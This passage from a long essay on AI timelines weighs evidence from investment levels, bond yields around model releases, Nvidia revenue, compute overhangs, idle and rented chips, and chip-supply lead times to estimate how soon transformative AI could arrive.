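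I is the total investment over the four years ($2,452 billion), K is the capital before the boom ($620 billion), and d is the share of capital that wears out each year (0.25). The result is about 2.7. The investments would lose money if the jump were smaller.

By itself, a 2.7-fold jump adds only about 5 percentage points to growth between now and 2030, because the AI sector started at about 3% of the economy. The paper also includes scenarios with up to 58 points, in which one or two more jumps of the same size arrive in 2029 and 2030. It gives each later jump a 50% chance because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The spending data doesn't support that figure and is evidence only for the first jump.

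In the same model, planned spending is far below what some AI executives' predictions would justify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by about 2028. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times the AI sector's output after the first jump, and reaching it would take roughly three more jumps. Companies that expect this should want far more capital than the five largest spenders plan to have by the end of 2027, although shortages of power and chips may keep them from building faster.

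For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of another jump. The S&P 500 pays about 1% of its price in dividends. If shareholders require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by around 7% a year, which in the model means a 4% chance of a jump each year. This estimate is fragile because it assumes a 5% premium for the risk of owning shares, and with a premium of 3% the chance falls below 3%. Companies also return a lot of money through share buybacks, which dividends leave out, so shareholders may expect growth slower than 7%.

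### How investors can be wrong, or right and silent

The simplest reason investors might miss a small gap is that they don't believe in it. Professional economic forecasters were slow to react even after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In their first survey afterwards, they lowered their median forecast of productivity growth over the next ten years to 1.3% a year, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026). They began to raise it only a year later, and by early 2026 it had reached 1.8%. They may turn out to be right, but their record shows that professionals can see a major new technology without changing their forecasts much.

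Investors may also expect competition to keep profits low. If several companies could build transformative AI at about the same time, they might have to sell it cheaply, and most of the benefit would go to customers. But this is a poor explanation for the low spending of 2020. On the figures Cotra used, a company that kept 0.01% of $100 trillion a year would have earned $10 billion a year from a training run costing at most $1 billion. Investors who believed such a run would work would very probably have paid for it.

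High spending can be just as misleading. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that the American AI boom is a bubble near its peak. His warning signs include cash shortages at AI companies, a developing price war and trouble among the private lenders that finance data centres. He also expects AI's effect on productivity to disappoint. Sales so far don't fit this view well. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. But telecommunications companies in the 1990s also had real customers and still laid far more optical fibre than those customers needed.

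Companies can overspend even if they all judge the technology correctly. Wachter and Wachter compare the boom to a race in which the winner takes most of the market. Each company invests as if it might win, so together they build more than the market can support. When Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor, Amazon's spending still implies a 2.0-fold rise in productivity and Oracle's a 6.1-fold rise, so the race doesn't explain the whole boom. However, a company with monopoly power may invest less than its expectations justify, to keep its prices high.

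Share prices are also an imperfect guide to expected profits, because people may buy AI shares as insurance. Someone who fears that AI will take her job could want shares that rise if it does, and might pay more for them than their expected profits justify. Chen discusses this kind of hedging in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026).

Investors who expect transformative AI may have no profitable way to act on that belief. A trader who bets that long-term interest rates will rise makes money only if other people come to agree with her. If they agree only as the economy is being transformed, she will be either dead or so rich that her winnings hardly matter. She would do better to spend her money now, but one person's spending barely affects prices.

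### What interest rates should show

Managers may be overconfident about their own products, but long-term interest rates depend on everyone who lends or borrows. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain why expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in 30 years, or to have been killed by AI by then, have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

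The effect may be smaller than it sounds, even in the simplest theory. Take the extreme case, in which transformative AI makes bonds worthless to their owners, because they are dead or already have everything they want. If this has probability p within h years, and the real rate would otherwise be r, the yearly yield y on an h-year bond is given by:

1 + y = (1 + r) × (1 − p)^(−1/h)

If the ordinary rate is 2%, a 10% chance of such an outcome within 30 years raises the 30-year yield to only 2.4%. A 30% chance raises it to 3.2%, and a 50% chance to 4.4%.

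It is hard to infer a probability from a yield because nobody can observe what the rate would be without AI. Wachter and Wachter give the real yield on 30-year US government bonds as 2.7%. The formula implies a 19% chance of the extreme outcome if the rate would otherwise be 2%, a 39% chance if it would be 1%, and no chance if it would be 2.7%. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) interprets high long-term yields as a sign that investors expect AI to speed up growth, whereas Chow and colleagues saw low yields as a sign that they didn't. Government borrowing and the outlook for inflation also affect yields.

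Economists disagree about whether transformative AI should push interest rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that AI could raise rates well before it arrives, and a Blockworks newsletter gives his estimate as 16%. A year later he published a model with the opposite result, in which people who live on their wages and can't buy risky assets save heavily in case AI replaces them, driving the safe rate down. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to nearly zero while economic growth rises from 2% to 11%. Maresca considers the two results the ends of the theoretically possible range. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth of about 7% raises the safe rate by only half a percentage point, because greater uncertainty also makes people save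 more.

Chow and colleagues support their view with a comparison across countries, in which medium-term real interest rates were higher where expected and actual growth were higher. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship. But no country in any such comparison has grown at 30% a year, so the data can't show what people would do if they expected that.

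Even a perfect measure of expected growth would be weak evidence about how much compute transformative AI needs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they expect different rates of AI progress. An investor could be sure that very capable AI is close and still expect ordinary growth, so she would buy the same bonds as someone who thinks AI is decades away.

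### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in yields are more informative than their level, since much of what determines the level stays the same from one week to the next. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how US bond yields change around AI model releases. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

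To check whether this was chance, the two economists drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields changed around them. Within 15 trading days of a release, the real declines were larger than almost all the random ones. After a correction for testing many bonds, changes this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 trading days on each side, the figure is 13%, too high to rule out chance. A second test, which shifts the whole series of yields forwards and backwards in time, gives weaker results, 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one.

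Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using the forecasting site Metaculus, where users predict when general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases, and the corrected probability of such a result by chance was 0.7%. Yields hardly moved around the other 13. Across all 30 releases, yields tended to fall more when the forecast moved further towards an earlier date.

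Yields fell on good news about AI, although the simplest theory predicts a rise. In the economists' model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to make people expect slower growth. A fall in the chance of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation, because it would have raised the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds by the same proportion, but the prices of ordinary long-term bonds rose more.

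One possible explanation is that AI makes the US government a safer borrower. Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. The fall of 0.09 points that they report around model releases would then correspond to only about 0.013 points of extra growth a year, a tiny fraction of what transformative AI would bring. The explanation also assumes that Congress would keep the extra revenue rather than return it through tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s. And it fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that the price of insurance against a US government default mostly behaved as it did around random dates.

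Other patterns make the result harder to interpret. The share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, showed little unusual movement around the releases. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall when companies release models whose weights they keep secret and rise when they release models that anyone can download. If each release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, 30 releases in three years would have lowered them by 3 points. AllianceBernstein still described long-term yields as elevated in June 2026, so the declines must have faded or other forces must have outweighed them.

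The study is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but poor evidence about how much more compute transformative AI needs. Yields could fall on good news whether investors thought it was three orders of magnitude of compute away or nine.

### Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue

Forecasters can use AI revenue to estimate when AI will become transformative, without estimating the compute required. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, asked when AI would earn as much as all the people whose work can be done remotely. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil multiplied this by four to get about $30 trillion for the whole world, then lowered it to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

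He measured the industry by Nvidia's revenue because Nvidia publishes its results every quarter and sells chips to most of the large AI developers. If the revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown in nearly a straight line, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the yearly rate. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. He preferred a middle projection, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes about 17 months and the one after that about two years. His median estimate was that all remote work would be automated in around 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

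He expected a slowdown mainly because of the history of the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He thought AI would escape this pattern only after it had automated much of the economy, because he doubted that automating AI research alone would speed up progress.

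The straight line has been a poor fit since Erdil wrote. Capital spending by the five companies that Wachter and Wachter track grew by $155 billion in 2025 and should grow by about $370 billion in 2026. Not all of this spending goes to Nvidia's chips, but the increases suggest that demand for AI hardware is growing by a large percentage each year rather than by a fixed amount. Anthropic's sales show the expected slowdown more clearly. They doubled about 1.3 times in one quarter and about 0.6 times in the next, a sharper fall than Erdil assumed, though this is only one company over two quarters.

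A more basic weakness is that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies pay to build AI, not what AI earns. It rises in both bubbles and justified booms, so it can't independently confirm the spending figures. Erdil also gave the industry's revenue per chip, which avoids this problem. In early 2025 it was roughly $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent, and it had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had become much more capable. He wouldn't have been surprised to see it fall by 2030.

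It now seems to be higher, at least at Anthropic. At $2 an hour per chip, the company's compute bill would rent about 2.3 million H100s, so its revenue is around $30,000 a year per chip. An H100 is rated at about 1e15 FLOP per second, which is also Cotra's estimate for the human brain. Anthropic therefore earns about a sixth as much for each brain's worth of computation as the $175,000 that Wachter and Wachter assume a person doing cognitive work produces.

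## Checking for compute that could have been used but was not

Training runs that failed to produce transformative AI are evidence only about the amounts of compute that have been tried. In a compute overhang, one large purchase of compute might be enough to produce transformative AI, no matter how long the field has gone without it. Forecasters don't all mean the same thing by "compute overhang".

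### What people mean by an overhang

*Taboo “compute overhang”* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reports that the author's friends defined the term in several different ways. The most common definition was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim means nothing until someone specifies the methods. He advised people to avoid the term or define it each time they use it. His best candidate for a definition was the extent to which "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up."

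LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives an older meaning, that new algorithms suddenly make much better use of existing computers. Here, that counts as algorithmic progress. Other people mean that a finished model costs so little to run that its developer could start a huge number of copies at once. That affects how quickly the world would change after transformative AI arrives, but has little to do with how much compute it takes to develop it.

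Four other situations do bear on the remaining gap:

- A company has the money for a much larger training run and doesn't spend it.
- Chips stand idle, or do other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.
- Customers could pay for a model to work much longer on each task than it does now.
- A model has abilities that nobody has yet found a way to draw out.

Unspent money and spare chips could make the next model larger. Existing models would also do more if they were given more compute for inference or if their hidden abilities were drawn out. The gains from these four sources can't simply be added together, because larger training runs and longer inference need the same chips.

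### Jones's argument of July 2020

Two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that companies could already build something vastly more powerful. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months."

He began by arguing that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could each have put $1 billion into one model, since together they spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

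If GPT-3's compute cost $5 million, as estimated, $1 billion would buy 200 times as much. Jones thought the estimate was too high because it assumed $10,000 chips running at 30 trillion FLOP per second, while a $1,000 gaming card could in principle reach 125 trillion, or about 40 times as much per dollar. He doubted that anyone could achieve this in practice, since GPT-3 would otherwise have appeared much sooner. But even a fivefold saving would let $1 billion buy 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and he settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 times.

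Jones then looked for obstacles to such a run other than money. The most worrying came from OpenAI's own research, which suggested that the steady gains from scaling would break down at about 9e23 FLOP, only three times GPT-3's compute. He guessed that this limit came from the short passages of text used in the experiments. In the comments on the post, the writer Gwern Branwen replied that the estimate was very vague and that the true limit could be up to 100 times higher. GPT-4 later used about 24 times as much compute as the supposed limit and was far better than GPT-3.

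Jones quickly dismissed three other obstacles. The data needed grew with the square root of compute, so a run 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books alone contain more than that. Running the finished model would cost about $2 a page, which is cheap compared with a human writer. Competition between similar models might drive profits towards zero, but he thought models could replace enough human work for many companies to make money.

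He was less sure about the engineering. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and its design meant that the compute needed for longer passages rose with the square of their length. Connecting 500,000 chips would also be a very different problem from connecting 500. He expected researchers to solve both problems, though possibly not within months.

Chip supply was the other difficulty. The chips for GPT-3 amounted to about 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a quarter, so a run 100 times larger would take an entire quarter's sales. If several companies attempted runs that large at once, there might not be enough chips, and manufacturers couldn't expand production much within months.

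### Why Google had not already done it

One reader objected that Google, which had invented the Transformer and had plenty of money, hadn't already trained such a model. Branwen answered that Google's researchers didn't believe it would work. He expanded on this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), named after the idea that simple neural networks become more intelligent mainly by getting more compute and data. He thought the limit was "less hardware than human".

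According to Branwen, Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories, cared about practical results and would build large models mostly for products such as Google Translate. DeepMind, the other, thought general intelligence required reproducing the brain's abilities module by module. It would spend heavily on a design that had solved a hard problem, as it did with AlphaStar, but it wouldn't risk the company on scale alone. OpenAI had much less money than Google and was betting on an idea that its rivals dismissed. Branwen quoted Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, as saying that researchers who had the data and the compute still needed conviction.

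Another reader wondered whether Google might be right, since scaling up the algorithms of 1997 would also have improved them without necessarily making them worth the money. Jones replied that a company that thought there was a 30% chance of this should still spend $1 billion on the 70% chance that Google was wrong, because the prize was a trillion-dollar technology. That follows if the winner can keep a good part of the prize, which is less certain.

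Later events support Branwen's diagnosis. In 2022 he judged that Google Brain and DeepMind had both "moved enormously towards scaling", citing large models such as Chinchilla and PaLM. Both had had the hardware and the budgets all along. So at least some of the companies with money in 2020 doubted that scaling would work, and their low spending is only weak evidence of a large gap.

### What happened to the forecast

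Nobody trained a model with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute within months. When a reader pointed this out nine months later, Jones called his post "pretty 'shrill'" and said he regretted not making more concrete predictions. He had assumed other people would be about as shaken by GPT-3 as he was, but his reaction was unusual. He still believed the overhang was orders of magnitude, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than he expected.

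In 2022, PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times GPT-3's compute and came out in March 2023, 32 months after the post. In 2025, Grok 4 used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute for around $490 million, so even the top of Jones's range eventually cost less than $1 billion. Jones was roughly right about what companies could afford but badly wrong about how soon they would train such large models.

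Disbelief in scaling can't explain the whole delay, because OpenAI believed in it and still needed almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It had to find money, chips and ways to make the chips work together. Google had more of all three, but after its researchers accepted scaling, its next increase in compute was eightfold rather than 100-fold. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large chip orders. It's unclear how much of the delay came from supply, engineering or ordinary caution, because nobody placed the $1 billion order in 2020 and saw what problems arose.

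Jones also predicted that if a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 clearly outdid people across much of the economy, investors would pay for still larger ones, and that if it didn't, progress would fall back to the pace of Moore's law. Grok 4 did not outdo people across the economy, but progress has not slowed to that pace. Companies have kept scaling up because models became useful enough to sell at a much lower level of ability.

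### Comparing an overhang with the gap

An overhang matters for forecasts only in proportion to the distance left. In orders of magnitude, its size is:

overhang = log10(largest run a company could soon carry out ÷ largest run so far)

By cost, Jones's overhang was log10($1 billion ÷ $5 million), or 2.3 OOMs, and with cheaper compute it was 3. Transformative AI could have arrived suddenly, just by spending available money, only if the remaining gap was no larger than the overhang. Even a gap that small wouldn't make a sudden arrival likely, since the chips might be unavailable or the engineering might fail.

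GPT-3 was 12.5 OOMs below Davidson's median requirement of 1e36 FLOP, so on that estimate Jones's overhang covered less than a quarter of the gap. But the median requirement on Cotra's lifetime hypothesis was 1e27 FLOP, only 3.5 OOMs above GPT-3, so anyone who took that hypothesis seriously in 2020 had good reason to worry about the overhang.

With hindsight, the overhang was probably too small for transformative AI, though Google could have used it to build a remarkable language model years early. A run 200 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would have used 6e25 to 3e26 FLOP with 2020 methods. GPT-4 wasn't transformative, and its training was equivalent to about 6e26 FLOP with those methods. If algorithms improved only half as fast, in orders of magnitude, as this conversion assumes, GPT-4 falls inside the range, but GPT-4.5 is still above it.

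### The reserve for a larger run in 2026

Much less money is unused today. The budgets Jones looked at were about 20,000 times the cost of GPT-3. The four largest spenders' capital expenditure for 2026 is only about 700 times the cost of a $1 billion training run, and most of it is already going into AI. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that AI investment takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the build-out. A company that wants a far larger run next month would therefore have to take chips from other work.

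Leading AI developers could take over many chips now used for other purposes. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Including Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI, the share was probably still under half. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates for the five developers, which add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. The world total was about 16 million if chips enter use three months after their sale, or 12 million if they take six.

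For each of these groups of chips, the table gives the compute of a single training run using the group for 100 days at a third of its rated speed. It compares each run with the largest so far, taken as 1e27 FLOP.

| Chips devoted to one run | H100 equivalents | Compute in 100 days | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known data centre in November 2026 | 1.5 million | 4e27 FLOP | 0.6 OOMs |
| Everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 5e27 FLOP | 0.7 OOMs |
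| Everything the five laboratories used at the end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 2e28 FLOP | 1.2 OOMs |
| All working AI chips at the end of 2025 | 16 million | 5e28 FLOP | 1.7 OOMs |

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest data centre. A training run there is the most realistic case, although it would stop all other work at the site for over three months. The last row is a thought experiment, since such a run would shut down every AI service in the world and require thousands of sites to train one model together. The world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, and another tripling would add about half an OOM to that row.

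None of these amounts comes close to the gap of 6 OOMs that Davidson's median implies. Epoch AI's 2023 figure for required compute, about 3e33 FLOP in 2020 terms, leaves a gap of 3.5 OOMs, twice the largest overhang in the table. But that figure is uncertain by 3 OOMs either way, so a sudden arrival can't be ruled out. Under the earlier approximation of Cotra's prior, with everything below 1e30 FLOP removed, there is about a 4% chance that the requirement is within 0.6 OOMs of today's frontier and about an 11% chance that it is within 1.7. These are upper limits on the chance that redirecting existing chips would be enough, because they assume the training run itself would work.

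The reserve may also shrink. In You's example, two leading companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

### Rental prices and idle chips

Rental prices help show whether chips are sitting idle. Owners of idle chips gain by renting them out at any price above the running cost, so widespread idleness should push rental prices down, especially for old chips. Wiblin (2026) notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the cost of a given amount of compute fell by about 30% a year on average over the past ten years. But in 2026, the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose.

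SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rental price had risen 40% by April and describes a run on cloud companies' chips as demand for coding agents and open models soared. An H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 in early August, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn cited in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were renting old ones. Wiblin adds that many chips still work at full capacity six to eight years after manufacture.

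The evidence became less clear in November. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) that H100 rents were up nearly 60% in a year, though some analysts attributed this to tight credit. Cloud companies that can't borrow to buy new chips may pay more to rent old ones, so high rents don't necessarily mean that demand for AI is growing, though they would still be evidence against idle capacity. Late in the month, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks.

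The reports may cover different periods. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that rent for the newer B200 chip was 28% higher in November than in May, which is compatible with a fall at the end of the month. If the fall lasts, it will matter a good deal to investors but not much to the compute gap. Even if a third of the world's chips were idle, using them would raise the compute in use by half, or less than 0.2 OOMs.

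We also can't tell from rents whether busy chips could be used for more important work. Meta, for example, could move a chip to training even if it is fully occupied ranking videos. The estimates of the laboratories' share account for such chips, and they imply a much larger reserve than idle chips do.

### Getting more out of existing models

There is more room to increase compute at inference. Wiblin points out that recent models complete tasks near their time horizon for about 3% of the human cost, so they could think about 30 times longer before costing as much as a person. A company might well pay for that increase of 1.5 OOMs to replace its most expensive researchers. He expects this to produce only a one-off jump before progress returns to its earlier trend. The gain could be modest because both people and models get diminishing returns from thinking longer about the same problem.

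METR's rule of thumb is that a model always succeeds at about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. Making repeated attempts and recognising the good ones could therefore raise its success rate from a half to about two thirds at most. To go further, the model would have to use the extra time to work differently, which Wiblin thinks models are getting better at.

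There also aren't enough chips to increase inference compute 30-fold across all tasks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its models. If OpenAI had stopped all research, it could have doubled its inference compute, an increase of only 0.3 OOMs. That would allow 30 times as much thinking on roughly one task in 30. Such an increase could matter a lot for a small amount of very valuable work, such as AI research, but it couldn't transform the whole economy at once.

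We also can't subtract these OOMs directly from the training gap. In Ord's mathematics example, each OOM of inference was worth about two OOMs of reinforcement learning, but the ratio may be very different for other tasks. If 1.5 OOMs of inference were worth 3 OOMs of training compute on the tasks that matter, they would close a 3-OOM gap but only half of a 6-OOM gap.

Hidden abilities are the hardest to measure. Branwen argued in 2020 that bad prompts had lowered GPT-3's test scores, so people were underestimating a model they already had. In late 2025, many programmers abruptly decided that AI agents were useful. Wiblin attributes this change mostly to a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, which made fewer mistakes at each step of a long task, although the change seemed like another case of underestimated abilities.

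If an existing model could transform the economy given the right instructions and tools, the remaining compute gap would be zero. This is unlikely, because someone would probably have noticed. Around a billion people use OpenAI's products alone, and companies have strong reasons to look for such abilities. Andon Labs has gone further than most companies by letting AI models run real businesses. The AI manager of its Stockholm café handled the Swedish paperwork and hired two baristas, and the café sold more than $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries. But the manager also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

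## Turning the remaining gap into years

Forecasters who agree on the remaining compute gap can still disagree by a decade about the date, because they expect effective compute to grow at different rates. Effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 OOMs, on the lower of the two estimates given earlier. Growth could plausibly slow to about 3-fold a year, or 0.48 OOMs. This would happen if companies stopped raising their spending, so that only cheaper chips added compute (about 1.5-fold a year), and if methods improved 2-fold a year instead of 3-fold because researchers had less compute for experiments.

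The table starts in December 2026. Its last column assumes the fast rate until the end of 2030 and the slow rate after that.

| Remaining gap | 10.7-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10.7-fold until the end of 2030, then 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2.9 years (2029) | 6.3 years (2033) | 2.9 years (2029) |
| 6 OOMs | 5.8 years (2032) | 12.6 years (2039) | 7.9 years (2034) |
| 8 OOMs | 7.8 years (2034) | 16.8 years (2043) | 12.0 years (2038) |

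If the gap is 8 OOMs and growth slows, the first 4.2 OOMs take just over four years at the fast rate, and the other 3.8 take eight more years. A gap of 3 OOMs closes before the slowdown begins, so the slowdown doesn't affect it. Errors in the estimated requirement also cause longer delays after a slowdown. If the estimate is one OOM too low, the gap closes one year later than forecast at the fast rate and two years later at the slow rate.

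### When the money runs out

Carey made the first careful argument for a slowdown in July 2018, soon after OpenAI published its chart. Compute in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A small slip in the conversion makes these figures slightly too long. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which hardly changes his dates.)

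He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preparatory runs. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, so he took that as the most a company could spend on one experiment. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could perhaps spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the same share it spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project. That would extend the trend by about another year. If specialised chips made computation 1,000 times cheaper, the trend might last ten years in all. He stressed that these were upper bounds.

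The trend did stop sooner, as compute in the largest runs barely grew between 2018 and 2021, long before any company had spent $20 billion on one. On Carey's figures, a company spending $20 billion in early 2022 would have trained a model with about 1.1e27 FLOP. The largest run that year, PaLM, used 2.5e24 FLOP. Claude Mythos probably reached 1.1e27 FLOP in 2026, four years later, for about $1 billion.

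Carey was therefore right that the pace couldn't last, but a lack of money didn't end it. His limit on private spending was also far too low, since four companies now expect more than $700 billion of capital expenditure in a single year. A commenter on *On AI and Compute* anticipated part of this in 2019, arguing that manufacturers would build more factories if someone was willing to pay for a huge number of processors.

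Carey also named milestones that the trend would pass. One was the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, about 6e26 FLOP by the median estimate he used. The field has now passed it without producing transformative AI. Another, about 16 times higher, was based on the 300 years a person would need to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero did. He considered both milestones plausible but very uncertain guides to general intelligence. More simply, he suggested that anyone who thought general AI was further beyond AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was beyond AlexNet should expect it to take more than six years, a test that has held up well.

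Carey's calculation is still useful with current numbers. The largest run costs about $1 billion, and the cost is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach one percent of US output, now about $315 billion, in 4.6 years, in mid-2031. If no company will spend more than $100 billion on one run, the cost would reach that limit in 2030. Spending could then grow only about as fast as the economy, unless AI itself had made the economy grow much faster. This is the main reason to expect a slowdown around 2030, though Carey's experience suggests that this is the latest likely end of the trend rather than its expected end.

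### Lead times and chip supply

Companies may also be unable to build fast enough. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
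| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Long lead times matter because investors prefer to scale up in stages. A thousandfold increase would cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the products and then decide whether to continue. The longer each stage takes to build, the later they can make the next decision.

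OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute when the essay appeared, and its stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times the essay projects one around 2035. That delay is larger than the rule of one extra year per OOM seems to imply. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 OOMs, which would move the date only to 2032 or 2033. The essay gets the later date by letting the delays accumulate as the stock grows. It also allows for the possibility that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months.

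In its simpler form, the rule only moderately lengthens the time needed to close the gap. At 3.6-fold growth a year, training compute takes 1.8 years to gain an OOM. Adding a year per OOM raises that to 2.8 years, or 2.3-fold growth a year. If methods still improve 3-fold a year, closing a gap of 8 OOMs then takes 9.6 years instead of 7.8. The slow rate in the first table would also require methods to improve more slowly.

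Companies can shorten lead times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one to two years is more typical for a project of that size, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors may also learn enough from early tests of a model that they don't need to wait for its sales. The slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing faster now than when Epoch AI wrote, and Anthropic's is growing faster still. But Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years anyway, because laboratories could give them a larger share of their chips, so the lack of a slowdown does not yet properly test the argument.

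Factory capacity also limits growth. AI's use of chips has grown much faster than the chip industry, partly because manufacturers have shifted capacity from phones, computers and other products, and this can continue only until AI uses nearly all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takes a quarter of the world's advanced chips and memory in 2026, that its needs grow 50% a year and that total output grows 10%. Its share would be 86% in 2030 and would reach 100% during 2031. From then on, the number of chips for AI could grow only as fast as manufacturers add factories, which take four to five years to build. Different starting numbers would change the date, but AI's chip use can't keep growing faster than total output indefinitely.

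### What a slowdown does to time horizons

A slowdown in compute may also slow the improvement of methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this implies for METR's time horizons. They made three main assumptions:

1. A model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of methods A.
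2. Methods improve through experiments that use compute E, and ideas may become harder to find as methods get better.
3. Training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate.

The first assumption leads to this relation:

growth of time horizon = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

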